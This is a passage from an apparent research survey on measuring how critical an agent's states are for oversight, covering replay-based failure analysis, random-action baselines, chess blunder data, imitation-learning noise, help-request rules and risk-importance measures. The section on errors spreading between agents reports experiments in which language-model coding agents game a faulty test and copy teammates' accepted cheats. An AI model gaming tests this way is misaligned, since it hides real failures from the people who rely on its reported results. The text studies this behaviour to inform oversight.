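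In *ReplayRCA*, a model chooses a step and proposes a correction, which Canale and Soulis test by running it. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than repeating the original action did. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is uncertain. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a correction that worked. Requiring GPT-6.1 Sol to use the shortcut of changing the last step lowered its causal repair from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

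The models that were best at choosing the expected step weren't always the best at repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models' most common choice in 87% of the runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for causal repair. This suggests that label accuracy is a poor substitute for testing a correction. But a successful correction doesn't necessarily show where the failure began, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. A researcher could look for that point by restarting the agent many times before and after each step and seeing where its success rate falls, as Shen, Tang and colleagues did for coding agents.

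Few researchers test their explanations of an agent's failure by restoring a state partway through the run and letting the same agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found one paper that did this, and the other found three.

### Restoring the state

A re-run is informative only if it starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restoring a saved environment achieves this, using a fixed program in place of a language model and tools that sometimes fail at random. They saved the environment in 24 different states and confirmed that the restored data matched the saved data. The restored run still differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data didn't include the position of the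 random number generator, so different tool calls failed. When the researchers saved that position too, all the differences disappeared.

Five restored copies agreed with one another every time, so comparing only the copies would have missed the error. In this test the error never changed the final result, because the program retried each tool until it worked. The error matters most for strict counterfactuals, which need the same random outcomes in both runs. For average success rates, new random outcomes are acceptable as long as the restored state is otherwise correct.

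The language model is another source of variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model on an outside company's servers, and all four replies they could compare differed from the earlier ones. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls gave identical replies. Researchers who depend on outside servers may therefore have to average over many runs.

Li, Wang and colleagues describe how much preparation reliable replay takes, even for coding tasks. They ran the correct solution to each task three times and dropped the task if the test results differed, which removed 7% to 9% of candidate tasks. They also kept fixed copies of software packages and recorded the replies to web requests. If a request in training didn't match a recorded one, they excluded the task.

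Running the branches also takes more computation. For the same number of ordinary training runs, their method used 321 GPU hours, compared with 188 without branches. In a smaller experiment, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared when restoring and replaying a state took somewhere between two and four times as much computation. Li, Zeng and colleagues reduced the computation by scoring the steps first and running branches only from promising ones. Preparing their training data took 19% more tokens than it did with a method that scored every step and ran no branches.

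Recorded replies don't cover new requests, and the live web may have changed since the original run. Researchers who use the live web would therefore have to run the control, which keeps the original action, at about the same time as the branches.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions can't be undone to test an alternative. *ReplayRCA* simulates refunds and emails, so it can restore the earlier state and try a different action. A company that has emailed a real customer can't do this. It could simulate the customer, or ask a model to predict the response, as the method CausalFlow does for steps it can't execute. The measured effect would then depend on how accurate the simulation or prediction was.

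Researchers can learn less about decisions that are hard to replay, including some of the most important ones. A file edit is fairly easy to replay in an isolated copy of a project. Payments, messages and changes to other people's records are much harder, yet mistakes there may do the most damage. A ranking that includes only replayable steps would leave these decisions out, however critical they were.

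## Do random actions resemble the errors a deployed policy makes?

Random-action loss measures how much is lost by departing from the agent's policy, so it can be low or negative in states where the policy itself is wrong, such as state C earlier. A supervisor's help would be most useful in those states.

### Mistakes that look important to the agent

Grushin and colleagues accept this and rely on the proxy score to make up for it. They argue that an agent chooses a fatal action because the same action worked well in similar situations during training. If the choice mattered in those situations, the agent's scores for its actions will be far apart there, and will usually stay far apart in the new situation, even though the agent now ranks the wrong action first. The supervisor then gets a warning even if the measured random-action loss is low.

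The alarm catches a mistake only if the agent's mistaken estimates have a large gap between actions. In state C, the true Q-values are 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the agent chooses the first action. One agent might estimate the values as 10, 0, 0 and 0. The gap between its highest and lowest estimates is 10, so the alarm sounds. Another agent might estimate them as 5.1, 5, 5 and 5. It also loses 10 by choosing the first action, but its gap is only 0.1, so the alarm does not sound.

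Silent mistakes are likely when the agent doesn't recognise a danger, perhaps because it never met that danger in training. In more than half of each agent's losses in Beamrider, the proxy score just before the loss was outside its top 5%. Some of these losses may have come from dangers the agent didn't recognise. In others, the ship may already have been doomed, in which case no action mattered and a low score was correct.

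A more accurate proxy could make this problem worse. Grushin and colleagues suggest training a proxy on a large set of measured random-action losses in future work. If it predicted those losses perfectly, it would be low whenever the agent's own action was the mistake. The current proxy can be high at these mistakes only because it is wrong about the random-action loss there. Grushin and colleagues concede that one might call these high values false positives.

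### Sixteen random moves and sixteen wrong ones

Random actions can also be a poor model of errors because they partly cancel, while a policy's errors can all push in the same direction. Suppose each move in Pong shifts the paddle one step up or down. If the moves are random and independent, each adds 1 to the average squared displacement, so after sixteen moves the paddle is typically about 4 steps from where it started, the square root of 16. An agent that misjudges the ball and moves the wrong way sixteen times ends up 16 steps away. It would typically take 256 random moves to drift that far.

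The measured loss can depend heavily on whether errors are random or persistent. Suppose the paddle starts in the right place, the ball arrives after the sixteenth move, and the paddle can hit it from up to six steps away. An agent that moves at random misses about 8% of the time, while one that keeps moving the wrong way always misses. If a miss lowers the return by 1, the loss is about 0.08 for random actions and 1 for the persistent error.

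Errors don't have to be identical for this to matter. If any two of the *n* moves have a correlation of *ρ*, then

*typical displacement = √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)*

For sixteen moves, a correlation of 0.1 raises the typical displacement from 4 to 6.3, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 11.7. A trained policy's errors are probably correlated, because an agent that misjudges a situation tends to repeat the wrong choice until the situation looks different to it.

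Random actions can also be too harsh a test, particularly when many actions are available. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) uses 20 as a conservative estimate of the average number of legal moves in a chess position. If a player would seriously consider three of them, 85% of uniform draws are moves the player would never make. With 100 legal moves and the same three candidates, the share is 97%. The average loss from a random move is then a poor estimate of the loss from the player's likely mistakes. It is too high if the moves the player would never make give away pieces, and too low if those moves are harmless and one of the three candidates is a trap.

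A supervisor would ideally weight the loss from each action by how often the agent wrongly chooses it, much as Spielberg and Azaria suggest. A uniform baseline instead gives every action the same probability in every state. It can still rank states well if the agent's errors are more common or more harmful in the states where random actions do the most damage. The evidence on whether this holds is mixed.

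### Does the replacement action matter?

One way to investigate this is to change the replacement action and see whether the results change. Pouget and colleagues reran their ranking experiments using random actions as the default instead of repeating the previous action. They report similar or slightly worse results, with differences of 10% or less in most games.

The detailed results support this less well than the summary suggests. These are some of the shares of steps in which the agent needed its original policy to recover 90% of its performance:

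| Task | Default: repeat the previous action | Default: random action |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 93% | 95% |
| Hero | 86% | 96% |
| Phoenix | 97% | 71% |
| CartPole | 22% | 61% |
| Breakout | 54% | 95% |
| Pong | 42% | 96% |
| Qbert | 84% | Target never reached |

Pouget and colleagues tried some tasks with two defaults, repeating the agent's previous action and taking a random one. The agent reached the target in 15 of these tasks when the default was to repeat. When the default was random, the share of steps was within 10 percentage points of its value under the repeat default in only seven of those 15 tasks, and in three the agent never reached the target.

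The claim holds better for a target of 50% and for the share of *states* kept, which stayed within 10 points in 14 of 18 tasks. The share of steps stayed that close in only six. Pouget and colleagues' summary of the differences doesn't show this for the Atari games, because it repeats the figures for states in place of the figures for steps.

In Pong, the agent can repeat its previous action for more than half of a game, but it can hardly ever act at random. This may be because repeating an action extends a choice the policy has just made, which is often still good a moment later, while a random action is more likely to undo it.

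Even if these shares matched closely, the two defaults could identify different decisions. For example, an agent might need a different 40% of its decisions under each default. Neither default comes from errors that an agent actually made.

A smaller experiment by Pouget and colleagues comes closer to real errors. They compared a CartPole policy that averaged the maximum reward of 200 with a weaker one that averaged 97 because they had stopped its training early. In the 10% of states that mattered most according to the stronger policy's ranking, the two policies chose the same action about 80% of the time. Across all the states considered, they agreed about 64% of the time. (CartPole has only two actions, so two policies that tossed coins would agree half the time.)

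Suppose there are 100 equally weighted states. The policies disagree in 36 of them, but only two of those are among the ten highest-ranked states. A supervisor who watched only those ten would miss the other 34 disagreements. Pouget and colleagues suggest that training first teaches an agent to act well in the most important states, so good and bad policies differ mostly in the others. The policies disagreed much more in the 10% of states that came up most often.

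If this is typical, error rates can be lower in more important states, at least for agents that have had some training. But the count of disagreements ignores how much reward is lost through each one. The two in the highest-ranked states might cause most of the falls. One could test this by correcting the weak policy in only the top 10% of states and measuring how much longer it keeps the pole up. The comparison also covers only one pair of policies on an easy task.

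### Random moves and human blunders in chess

Chess allows a much larger test because computers have produced tablebases, which list the result of perfect play from every position with up to a certain number of pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used one that covers positions with at most six pieces. They call a move a blunder if it turns a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

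One study of chess errors defines a position's blunder potential as the share of its legal moves that are blunders. This is the probability that a uniformly random move would be a blunder. The study therefore tests whether a random baseline can predict where people go wrong. The data cover 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an online chess server and 880,000 moves by top players in international tournaments. The study excludes positions that were already lost or in which no move was a blunder.

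People blundered much less often than a random player would, but their error rate rose steadily with blunder potential. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model fits the data fairly well. It assumes that a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If *β* is the blunder potential, then

*blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)*

The best fit is *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for the top players. The formula then gives these rates:

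| Blunder potential (random player) | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

The positions rank in the same order in all three columns, which supports using a random baseline to decide what to watch. But the random baseline understates the differences between positions. When blunder potential rises from 50% to 90%, a random player's error rate less than doubles, while the amateurs' rate rises sixfold.

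Blunder potential also mattered more than skill, which Anderson and colleagues measured by Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Yet amateurs rated 1800 blundered more often than amateurs rated 1200 when the stronger players' positions had a blunder potential 20 percentage points higher. Even players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 90% than players rated 1200 did at 30%.

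In online games where each player had three minutes in total, the blunder rate hardly depended on the time remaining once a player had more than about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, presumably because they spent longer on hard positions.

To compare these factors directly, Anderson and colleagues trained models to predict whether an amateur had blundered. They used 600,000 moves, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracy was:

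| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time remaining | 53% |
| Blunder potential and the opponent's possible replies | 75% |
| All of the above | 75% |

This is the best evidence that random actions can point to the situations where real errors happen. In an online quiz, 720 people who understand chess saw pairs of positions and were asked which one the player had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model on the same task.

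When Anderson and colleagues compared only positions with the same number of legal moves and the same number of possible blunders, blunder potential could no longer distinguish them. The opponent's possible replies still predicted, with an average accuracy of 70%, whether people blundered. Positions where a random player is equally likely to blunder can therefore differ in how often people blunder. When only one move was sound, for example, people blundered more often if the opponent would have had trouble exploiting the mistake, presumably because such blunders are harder to recognise.

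Skill also predicted blunders better within a single position. For 25 positions that came up often enough to study separately, a player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. In a few common positions, skill made no difference, and in some the stronger players blundered more. Anderson and colleagues couldn't explain this as a deliberate sacrifice, because the players had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up.

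The study supports using random actions to measure a position's difficulty, which differs from random-action loss because blunder potential compares each move with perfect play, while random-action loss compares it with what the agent would do. Suppose nine of a position's ten moves are blunders and a player always chooses one of the nine. Blunder potential is 90%, which correctly marks the position as dangerous. But if a sound move is worth 1 and a blunder 0, a random move is worth 0.1 on average and this player's move is worth 0, so the random-action loss is −0.1.

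To use blunder potential for other agents, researchers would therefore need a way to tell which actions are right, such as a tablebase or an exact model. A trained policy also may not make mistakes in the same situations as a person playing a simple endgame, often in a hurry.

### Predicting the mistakes people make

Researchers have since built models that predict people's moves in any chess position. They first checked whether a weakened chess program makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested Stockfish, a leading program, after limiting how many moves ahead it could search. Websites use this method to give amateurs an opponent they can beat.

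The weakened versions of the program chose the same move as a human player only 33% to 41% of the time. They also predicted strong players better than weak ones, even though they were meant to play at a lower level. Weakening a program to an amateur's level therefore doesn't make it commit an amateur's errors. Similarly, an agent weakened with random actions may earn the same average reward as a badly trained agent but make its mistakes in quite different situations.

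The study then trained models called Maia on human games, using 12 million games for each band of 100 rating points. At best, they predicted over 52% of moves, and each model was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. Monroe and colleagues report that the newest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves in online games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Choosing uniformly at random among 20 legal moves would be right 5% of the time.

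A model like this could supply the baseline distribution *b(a | s)* in the criticality formula. The replacement would then be a move that a player of a given level might make, with a probability that depends on the position. But these accuracy figures cover all moves, and many good moves are obvious, so a model could score well by predicting those and still predict blunders poorly.

A chess position, with a few facts such as the right to castle, contains everything needed to find the best move. Yet Maia-3's predictions improved substantially when Monroe and colleagues also gave it the seven previous positions. They suggest that players form plans and that their earlier moves reveal weaknesses. Two people who reached the same position in different ways may therefore be prone to different mistakes, and a score that depends only on the current state can't reflect that difference.

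### Fitting noise to a robot's errors

Most agents have no archive of millions of mistakes to learn from. Robotics researchers have used a simpler approach. They measure the size and direction of a robot's errors and generate random noise to match. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known example.

Their aim was to improve imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying a supervisor's demonstrations. A robot that copies imperfectly drifts into situations the supervisor never demonstrated, where it makes larger errors and drifts further. In early work on self-driving, for instance, a car steered towards the edge of the road and couldn't recover. *DART* disturbs the supervisor's actions during the demonstrations, so that the supervisor has to show how to recover. The disturbances should resemble the robot's future errors, which nobody knows in advance, so the method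 estimates them in stages:

1. Record some demonstrations.
2. Train the robot on them.
3. Compare the robot's chosen actions with the supervisor's in the demonstrated states.
4. Fit random noise to the differences and scale it to the expected size of the trained robot's errors.
5. Record more demonstrations with this noise added to the supervisor's actions, and repeat.

For continuous actions, the fitted noise has a normal distribution with covariance

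*Σ = average of (robot's action − supervisor's action)(robot's action − supervisor's action)ᵀ*

Suppose the differences in four states are 3 units left, 3 units right, 1 unit up and 1 unit down. The average squared error is 4.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so the fitted noise has a standard deviation of about 2.1 horizontally and 0.7 vertically. *Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (2017) reports that a robot learning to make a bed made larger grasping errors horizontally, so the noise fitted to them was also larger horizontally.

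When actions come from a fixed list, the method estimates only how often the robot and supervisor disagree, then picks uniformly among the other actions at that rate. This corrects how often errors happen but not which ones, so absurd actions remain as likely as plausible ones.

In a test where a robot had to push objects aside to reach a mustard bottle, the fitted noise raised the success rate from 49% to 79%. Doubling the scale of the noise lowered the success rate to 72%. In simulated walking tasks, fixed-size noise that was equal in all directions did badly.

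A further test by Laskey and colleagues suggests that matching the size of the errors mattered more than matching their direction on these tasks. They tried noise with randomly chosen directions and set its overall size by hand. At the right size it did about as well as the fitted noise, and at the wrong size it could do much worse. Uniformly random actions are not scaled to match the size of an agent's errors.

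Fitted noise also leaves out how one error can lead to another. In a task with a simulated humanoid, *DART*'s noise lowered the supervisor's reward by only 5% during data collection. DAgger, a competing method, collects data while the learner is partly in control, and the policies it ran earned over 80% less than the supervisor. DAgger began with one demonstration and *DART* with 50, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But a large difference is expected, because the supervisor corrects the robot's course after each disturbance, whereas a learner that has just made an error may make another.

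*DART* also draws its noise independently at each step and uses the same distribution in every state. Sixteen such disturbances partly cancel, like sixteen random moves of a paddle. Researchers would also have to fit the correlation between steps to reproduce persistent errors.

### Errors that spread between agents

Correlated errors are a particular concern when many copies of a language model work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specially to pass the faulty test.

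Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In experiments where Vaid placed a single accepted cheat in the record, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

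If each of 16 agents cheated independently with a probability of 7%, at least half of them would cheat in the same attempt less than once in 200,000 attempts. If one agent's cheating can persuade most of the others to cheat, at least half could cheat almost as often as a first agent does.

Agents can also make the same error without copying each other. In one experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated. Agents that receive the same instructions are exposed to the same influence, so their errors will tend to occur together.

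An agent's errors can also persist over time. Some agents saw an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, then received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of these, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%).

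Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, without any labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap may exaggerate the influence of neighbours. If cheating was easier on some problems, agents working on those problems would have cheated more themselves and had more cheating neighbours. But cheating also spread on the first problem, from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

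The effect was far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the experiments involved a faulty test, most used GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments show that errors can spread between agents, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

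Random actions would be a misleading way to measure the effect of this kind of error. Suppose an agent is about to submit honest work to a shared record. If we replace its program with random text, the submission fails the tests and gives the other agents nothing to copy, so the team loses very little. But most of the team may cheat too if the replacement is a cheat that passes the tests. Measuring only the first agent's reward would miss the effect on the other agents, whichever replacement we used.

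An agent can also err by saying nothing. Replacing its silence with random text would change almost nothing, so the random-action loss would be close to zero, but a warning can make a large difference. In a test with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. That fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. An honest agent that stays silent before the record marks the cheat as accepted therefore misses the best chance to stop the cheating.

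## Which baseline suits which oversight goal?

The right baseline depends on what someone plans to do with the score. In the three example states, suppose the agent takes a wrong action on 0.1% of visits to A, the disastrous action on 5% of visits to B, and the wrong action on every visit to C. Compared with the best action, its expected loss per visit is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 in A, 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 in B, and 10 in C. Suppose also that A comes up once in every run, B in one run out of ten, and C in one run out of a thousand.

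| Goal | What to measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a supervisor during operation | Expected correctable loss per visit | 0.01 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Explain a failed run | Correctable loss of the action the agent took | 10 if it erred | 30 if it erred | 10 |
| Certify the agent before release | Lowest possible return | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Tolerate random faults | Random-action loss | 7.49 | 6 | −2.5 |
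| Estimate ordinary risk | Expected loss per run | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

(Random-action loss is a little lower in A and B than before, because the agent itself now sometimes errs there.)

State C is the most urgent for a supervisor, but it occurs so rarely that it adds no more to the ordinary risk than A does. B adds the most, so an engineer who could fix only one state should fix B. Random-action loss ranks A first, although the agent almost never goes wrong there.

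An investigator who wants to explain a failure needs alternatives that the agent could have taken. A random or deliberately bad action mostly shows how the run could have gone even worse. The available alternatives also depend on the agent. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026) catalogues more than 40 measures of danger in traffic, including the time left before a driver has to brake to avoid a collision. The paper rates this measure as highly specific for human drivers, who mainly react by braking, but only moderately specific for automated vehicles, which can often avoid the collision in another way when it is too late to brake.

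Certification needs worst-case bounds, such as those from model checking, because an average can hide one disastrous action among many harmless ones. If the return must never fall below −5, states A and C pass whatever the agent does, and the tester only has to examine B. State C passes even though the agent always makes a mistake there, because the requirement rules out only disasters.

Random actions are a good baseline for a designer who expects random faults, such as corrupted commands. If the designer knows how the equipment fails, a measured fault distribution is better. For example, a controller that loses a message may repeat its last command, and Pouget and colleagues' Pong agent performed far better with repeated actions than with random ones.

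### When is it worth asking for help?

A simple estimate of what an agent gains by calling a supervisor is

*value of asking = (correctable loss) × (chance that the supervisor acts correctly) − (cost of asking)*

If the supervisor acts correctly 90% of the time and each call carries a penalty of 1, asking gives a net gain of 8 in state C and 0.35 in state B, but a net loss of about 0.99 in state A. Acting correctly includes acting in time, which would have been difficult for anyone supervising the Beamrider agents at full speed.

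The formula assumes that a supervisor who fails to help does no harm. If the supervisor takes a wrong action on 10% of visits to A, the expected loss there rises from 0.01 to 1, even before counting any loss from the call itself. In general, the gain is the agent's expected loss minus the supervisor's expected loss, minus any loss from asking. Handing over control in a highly critical state can therefore be a mistake if the agent makes better decisions there than the supervisor.

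Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed a rule for robots that learn from human demonstrations and can ask a person to take over. The user sets a budget, such as requesting help at 1% of steps. The method then works as follows:

1. Train several versions of the robot's policy on different samples of the demonstrations. A state is novel if these versions choose very different actions.
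2. Learn to estimate the (discounted) probability that the robot will complete the task if it carries on alone. The state's risk is 1 minus this probability.
3. Ask for help if the novelty or the risk is higher than in 99% of the states the robot has visited.
4. Return control when the robot and the person would act almost alike and the risk has fallen below its median.

The robot's risk of failure is close to the correctable loss if the person nearly always succeeds. If the person would complete the task with probability *h* and the robot with probability *r*, a takeover raises the chance of success by *h − r*, which is about 1 − *r* when *h* is near 1. In a dead end, where *h* is 0, a robot that asks for help whenever its risk of failure is high would keep asking even though nobody could help.

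Hoque and colleagues explain why simpler rules based on novelty or disagreement fall short. A novelty rule misses familiar but delicate moments, such as lowering an object onto a crowded shelf. Robot and person can disagree widely while the arm moves through open space, where precision hardly matters, while a small disagreement during a grasp can do harm.

They tested the method on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a cylinder. With help available, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. It succeeded in 18 with the novelty rule alone, 12 with the risk rule alone, and 17 with SafeDAgger, an older method in which the robot asks for help when it predicts a disagreement. With only 20 trials each, the differences between 17, 18 and 20 could be chance.

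The cost of asking includes the interruption as well as the work. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

*burden = (number of interventions) × (time lost in switching + human actions per intervention)*

In successful trials, the new method averaged 1.35 interventions and 21.3 human actions, compared with 4.0 interventions and 19.5 actions for SafeDAgger. If switching takes no time, SafeDAgger requires slightly less human work. If each switch takes as long as ten actions, the total work is equivalent to about 35 actions for the new method and 60 for SafeDAgger.

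Ten people supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game. With the new method, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, and the players found 33 pairs of cards. The best results with other methods were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs. This is direct evidence that a good rule for asking can help real supervisors, but the study was small and didn't compare the rule with asking at random.

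Choosing at random when to ask for help can be hard to beat. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. At each step, an agent in an unfamiliar version of its task chose whether to act or let an expert act. It had never worked with the expert during training. Each step of help reduced the agent's score by a fraction *α* of the expert's average reward per step. For example, if the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and *α* is 0.5, each step of help takes away 0.05 points. The researchers combined the results for several values of *α* because experts are more expensive for some users than for others.

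Most of the methods triggered a request for help when the situation looked unfamiliar or the agent seemed unsure, as measured by the entropy of its action probabilities or the gap between the top two. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Requesting help at random, at a suitable frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them.

Timing can still matter. When Danesh and colleagues trained a rule directly on the test tasks with the expert present, it did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. There were evidently good moments to ask the expert, but the agent's confidence was a poor way to find them, as one would expect if many of its mistakes were silent. The rules trained with the expert also tended to do better when they used the agent's raw observations rather than only its internal signals.

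The experts were programs, and the penalty for help was the same at every step. A penalty for each switch would put random timing at a large disadvantage, because a new coin toss at every step keeps passing control back and forth.

### What do people do with critical states?

A person may also want to know whether to trust an agent at all. The agent's own estimates of criticality are useful here even when they are wrong, because the person can check them against their own knowledge of the task. A perfectly accurate measure of criticality would not reveal the agent's misunderstandings. Huang and colleagues tested this idea in two studies.

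The Pong study divided 72 participants into six groups. One group read only that the agent won 95% of the time. The other five saw examples of states the agent supposedly considered critical. For one of these five groups, all the examples were correct. For the other four, the examples either omitted an important state, included a slightly unimportant one, included a clearly unimportant one, or showed the agent making the wrong move.

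Seeing a wrong move sharply reduced people's stated trust. Missing or unnecessary critical states had no clear effect on it, although a missing one can mean that the agent doesn't recognise a danger. People apparently notice a visible mistake much more easily than an omission.

Many participants also said they would take control when they didn't need to, including almost half of those who had seen the agent act correctly in similar critical states. This group seemed somewhat less inclined to take over than people who knew only the win rate, but the comparison is weak because each group had only about 12 people. The question was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by saying they would take over, and those who trusted their own play had little reason to leave the agent in charge.

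The second study used a simulated car on a motorway and had 60 participants. Huang and colleagues trained one policy for 10,000 rounds and another for 3,000. The two policies crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. For each policy, one group of participants watched a minute of driving, another saw the policy's actions in ten critical states, and a third saw its actions in random states.

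Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. They also reported more trust in the better policy, but this difference was not significant. This supports showing people critical states, since the crash rates alone would hardly have distinguished the two policies.

The same group was less inclined than the others to take over from either policy in critical situations. That could be dangerous with the worse policy, which couldn't handle at least two of the situations in the test. Huang and colleagues asked people what they would do instead of letting them drive, so the study doesn't show whether seeing the critical states would have led to fewer crashes. They also point out that their approach demands a lot of the user, who has to know the task and guess which states are missing from a short list.

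### Potential harm and actual contribution in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have long used separate measures for how much a part could matter and how much it matters now. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defines one measure for deciding which parts to improve and another for deciding which parts to keep reliable.

The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the current definitions. Risk achievement worth is the increase in risk if a part has failed or is always unavailable. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that would disappear if the part never failed. Let *R* be the current risk, *R₁* the risk if the part has failed, and *R₀* the risk if it never fails. Then

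*risk achievement worth (RAW) = R₁ / R*

*Fussell–Vesely importance (FV) = (R − R₀) / R*

If the part fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the current risk is *R = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀*. Dividing by *R* and rearranging gives

*FV = p(RAW − 1) / (1 − p)*

The failure probability therefore connects the two measures, as in this invented example:

| Part | Probability of failure | Risk achievement worth | Fussell–Vesely importance |
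|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| Pump | 10% | 4 | 33% |

A failed valve would multiply the risk by 100, but the valve is so reliable that a perfect one would remove only 1% of the current risk. Engineers should mainly keep the valve reliable. Replacing the pump with a better one would reduce risk far more than improving the valve.

The same distinction applies to an agent's states. The agent currently loses only 0.01 per run in state A, but it would lose 10 if an update made it err there every time. The same change would raise the loss in state B from 0.15 to 3 and make no difference in C, where the agent already fails. A developer should therefore fix B first, but test A most carefully after every update.

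Plants often combine the two measures. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the Commission's chairman, gives an example in which a part is highly significant if it meets any of three conditions:

- Its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth is above 2.
- Its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.1.
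- Its risk achievement worth is above 100.

The pump qualifies based on its contribution alone, and the valve qualifies under the combined condition. A part that almost never fails can still qualify if its failure would be serious enough.

The committee acknowledged that other applications use different thresholds and that nobody knew how any of these choices affected the frequency of accidents. It also acknowledged that parts that look unimportant individually can matter as a group, as with the two redundant valves earlier. The committee preferred to calculate directly how a decision would change the risk, and to use importance scores where that was too difficult. For an agent, the direct calculation would compare its failures with and without a proposed form of supervision.

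### Danger times frequency in driving tests

A self-driving car meets so few dangerous situations that testing it on ordinary roads takes an enormous distance. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, choose test scenarios with the score

*criticality = (probability of an accident in the scenario) × (frequency of the scenario on real roads)*

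The first factor, manoeuvre challenge, is the probability of an accident. It comes from simulations with a surrogate, a stand-in model of a driver, because the testers may not know how a new car will behave. The second factor, exposure frequency, comes from recordings of ordinary traffic.

Multiplying by frequency keeps the tests from concentrating on the worst cases. A meteor hitting a car is extremely dangerous, but as Feng and colleagues note, testing how cars cope with meteors would reveal nothing useful about how well they drive. The score can still be high for a common accident that no driver could avoid, so it is more useful to a tester estimating risk than to a supervisor deciding when to intervene.

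Testing mostly dangerous scenarios would exaggerate the accident rate, so each result needs a correction. If a scenario has frequency *P(x)* on the road and probability *q(x)* in the tests, its result counts with the weight

*weight = P(x) / q(x)*

Suppose one lane change in a thousand is dangerously tight, and the car crashes in 1% of the tight ones and never in the others. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 lane changes. A thousand randomly chosen tests would include about one tight lane change and probably no crash. If 900 of the tests are tight instead, about nine end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011, so the estimate is 9 × 0.0011/1,000, or again about one in 100,000.

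Feng and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is right on average even if the surrogate is wrong, as long as every scenario has some chance of selection. They therefore reserve a small share of the tests for scenarios outside the critical set. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) reports that in three case studies the method was several orders of magnitude faster than road testing and equally accurate.

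A poor surrogate can still make the result very uncertain. In the example, each of the 100 ordinary lane changes has a weight of about 10. One unexpected crash among them would raise the estimate from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. The tester would need many more ordinary tests to tell whether that crash was a fluke.

Someone who wants to find as many failures as possible, rather than estimate their frequency, may need another score. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) had a program control the cars around a simulated self-driving car and search for crashes. Rewarding the program for reaching states with a large gap between the best and average Q-values uncovered hardly more unsafe driving than a simple reward based on the distance to the car ahead.

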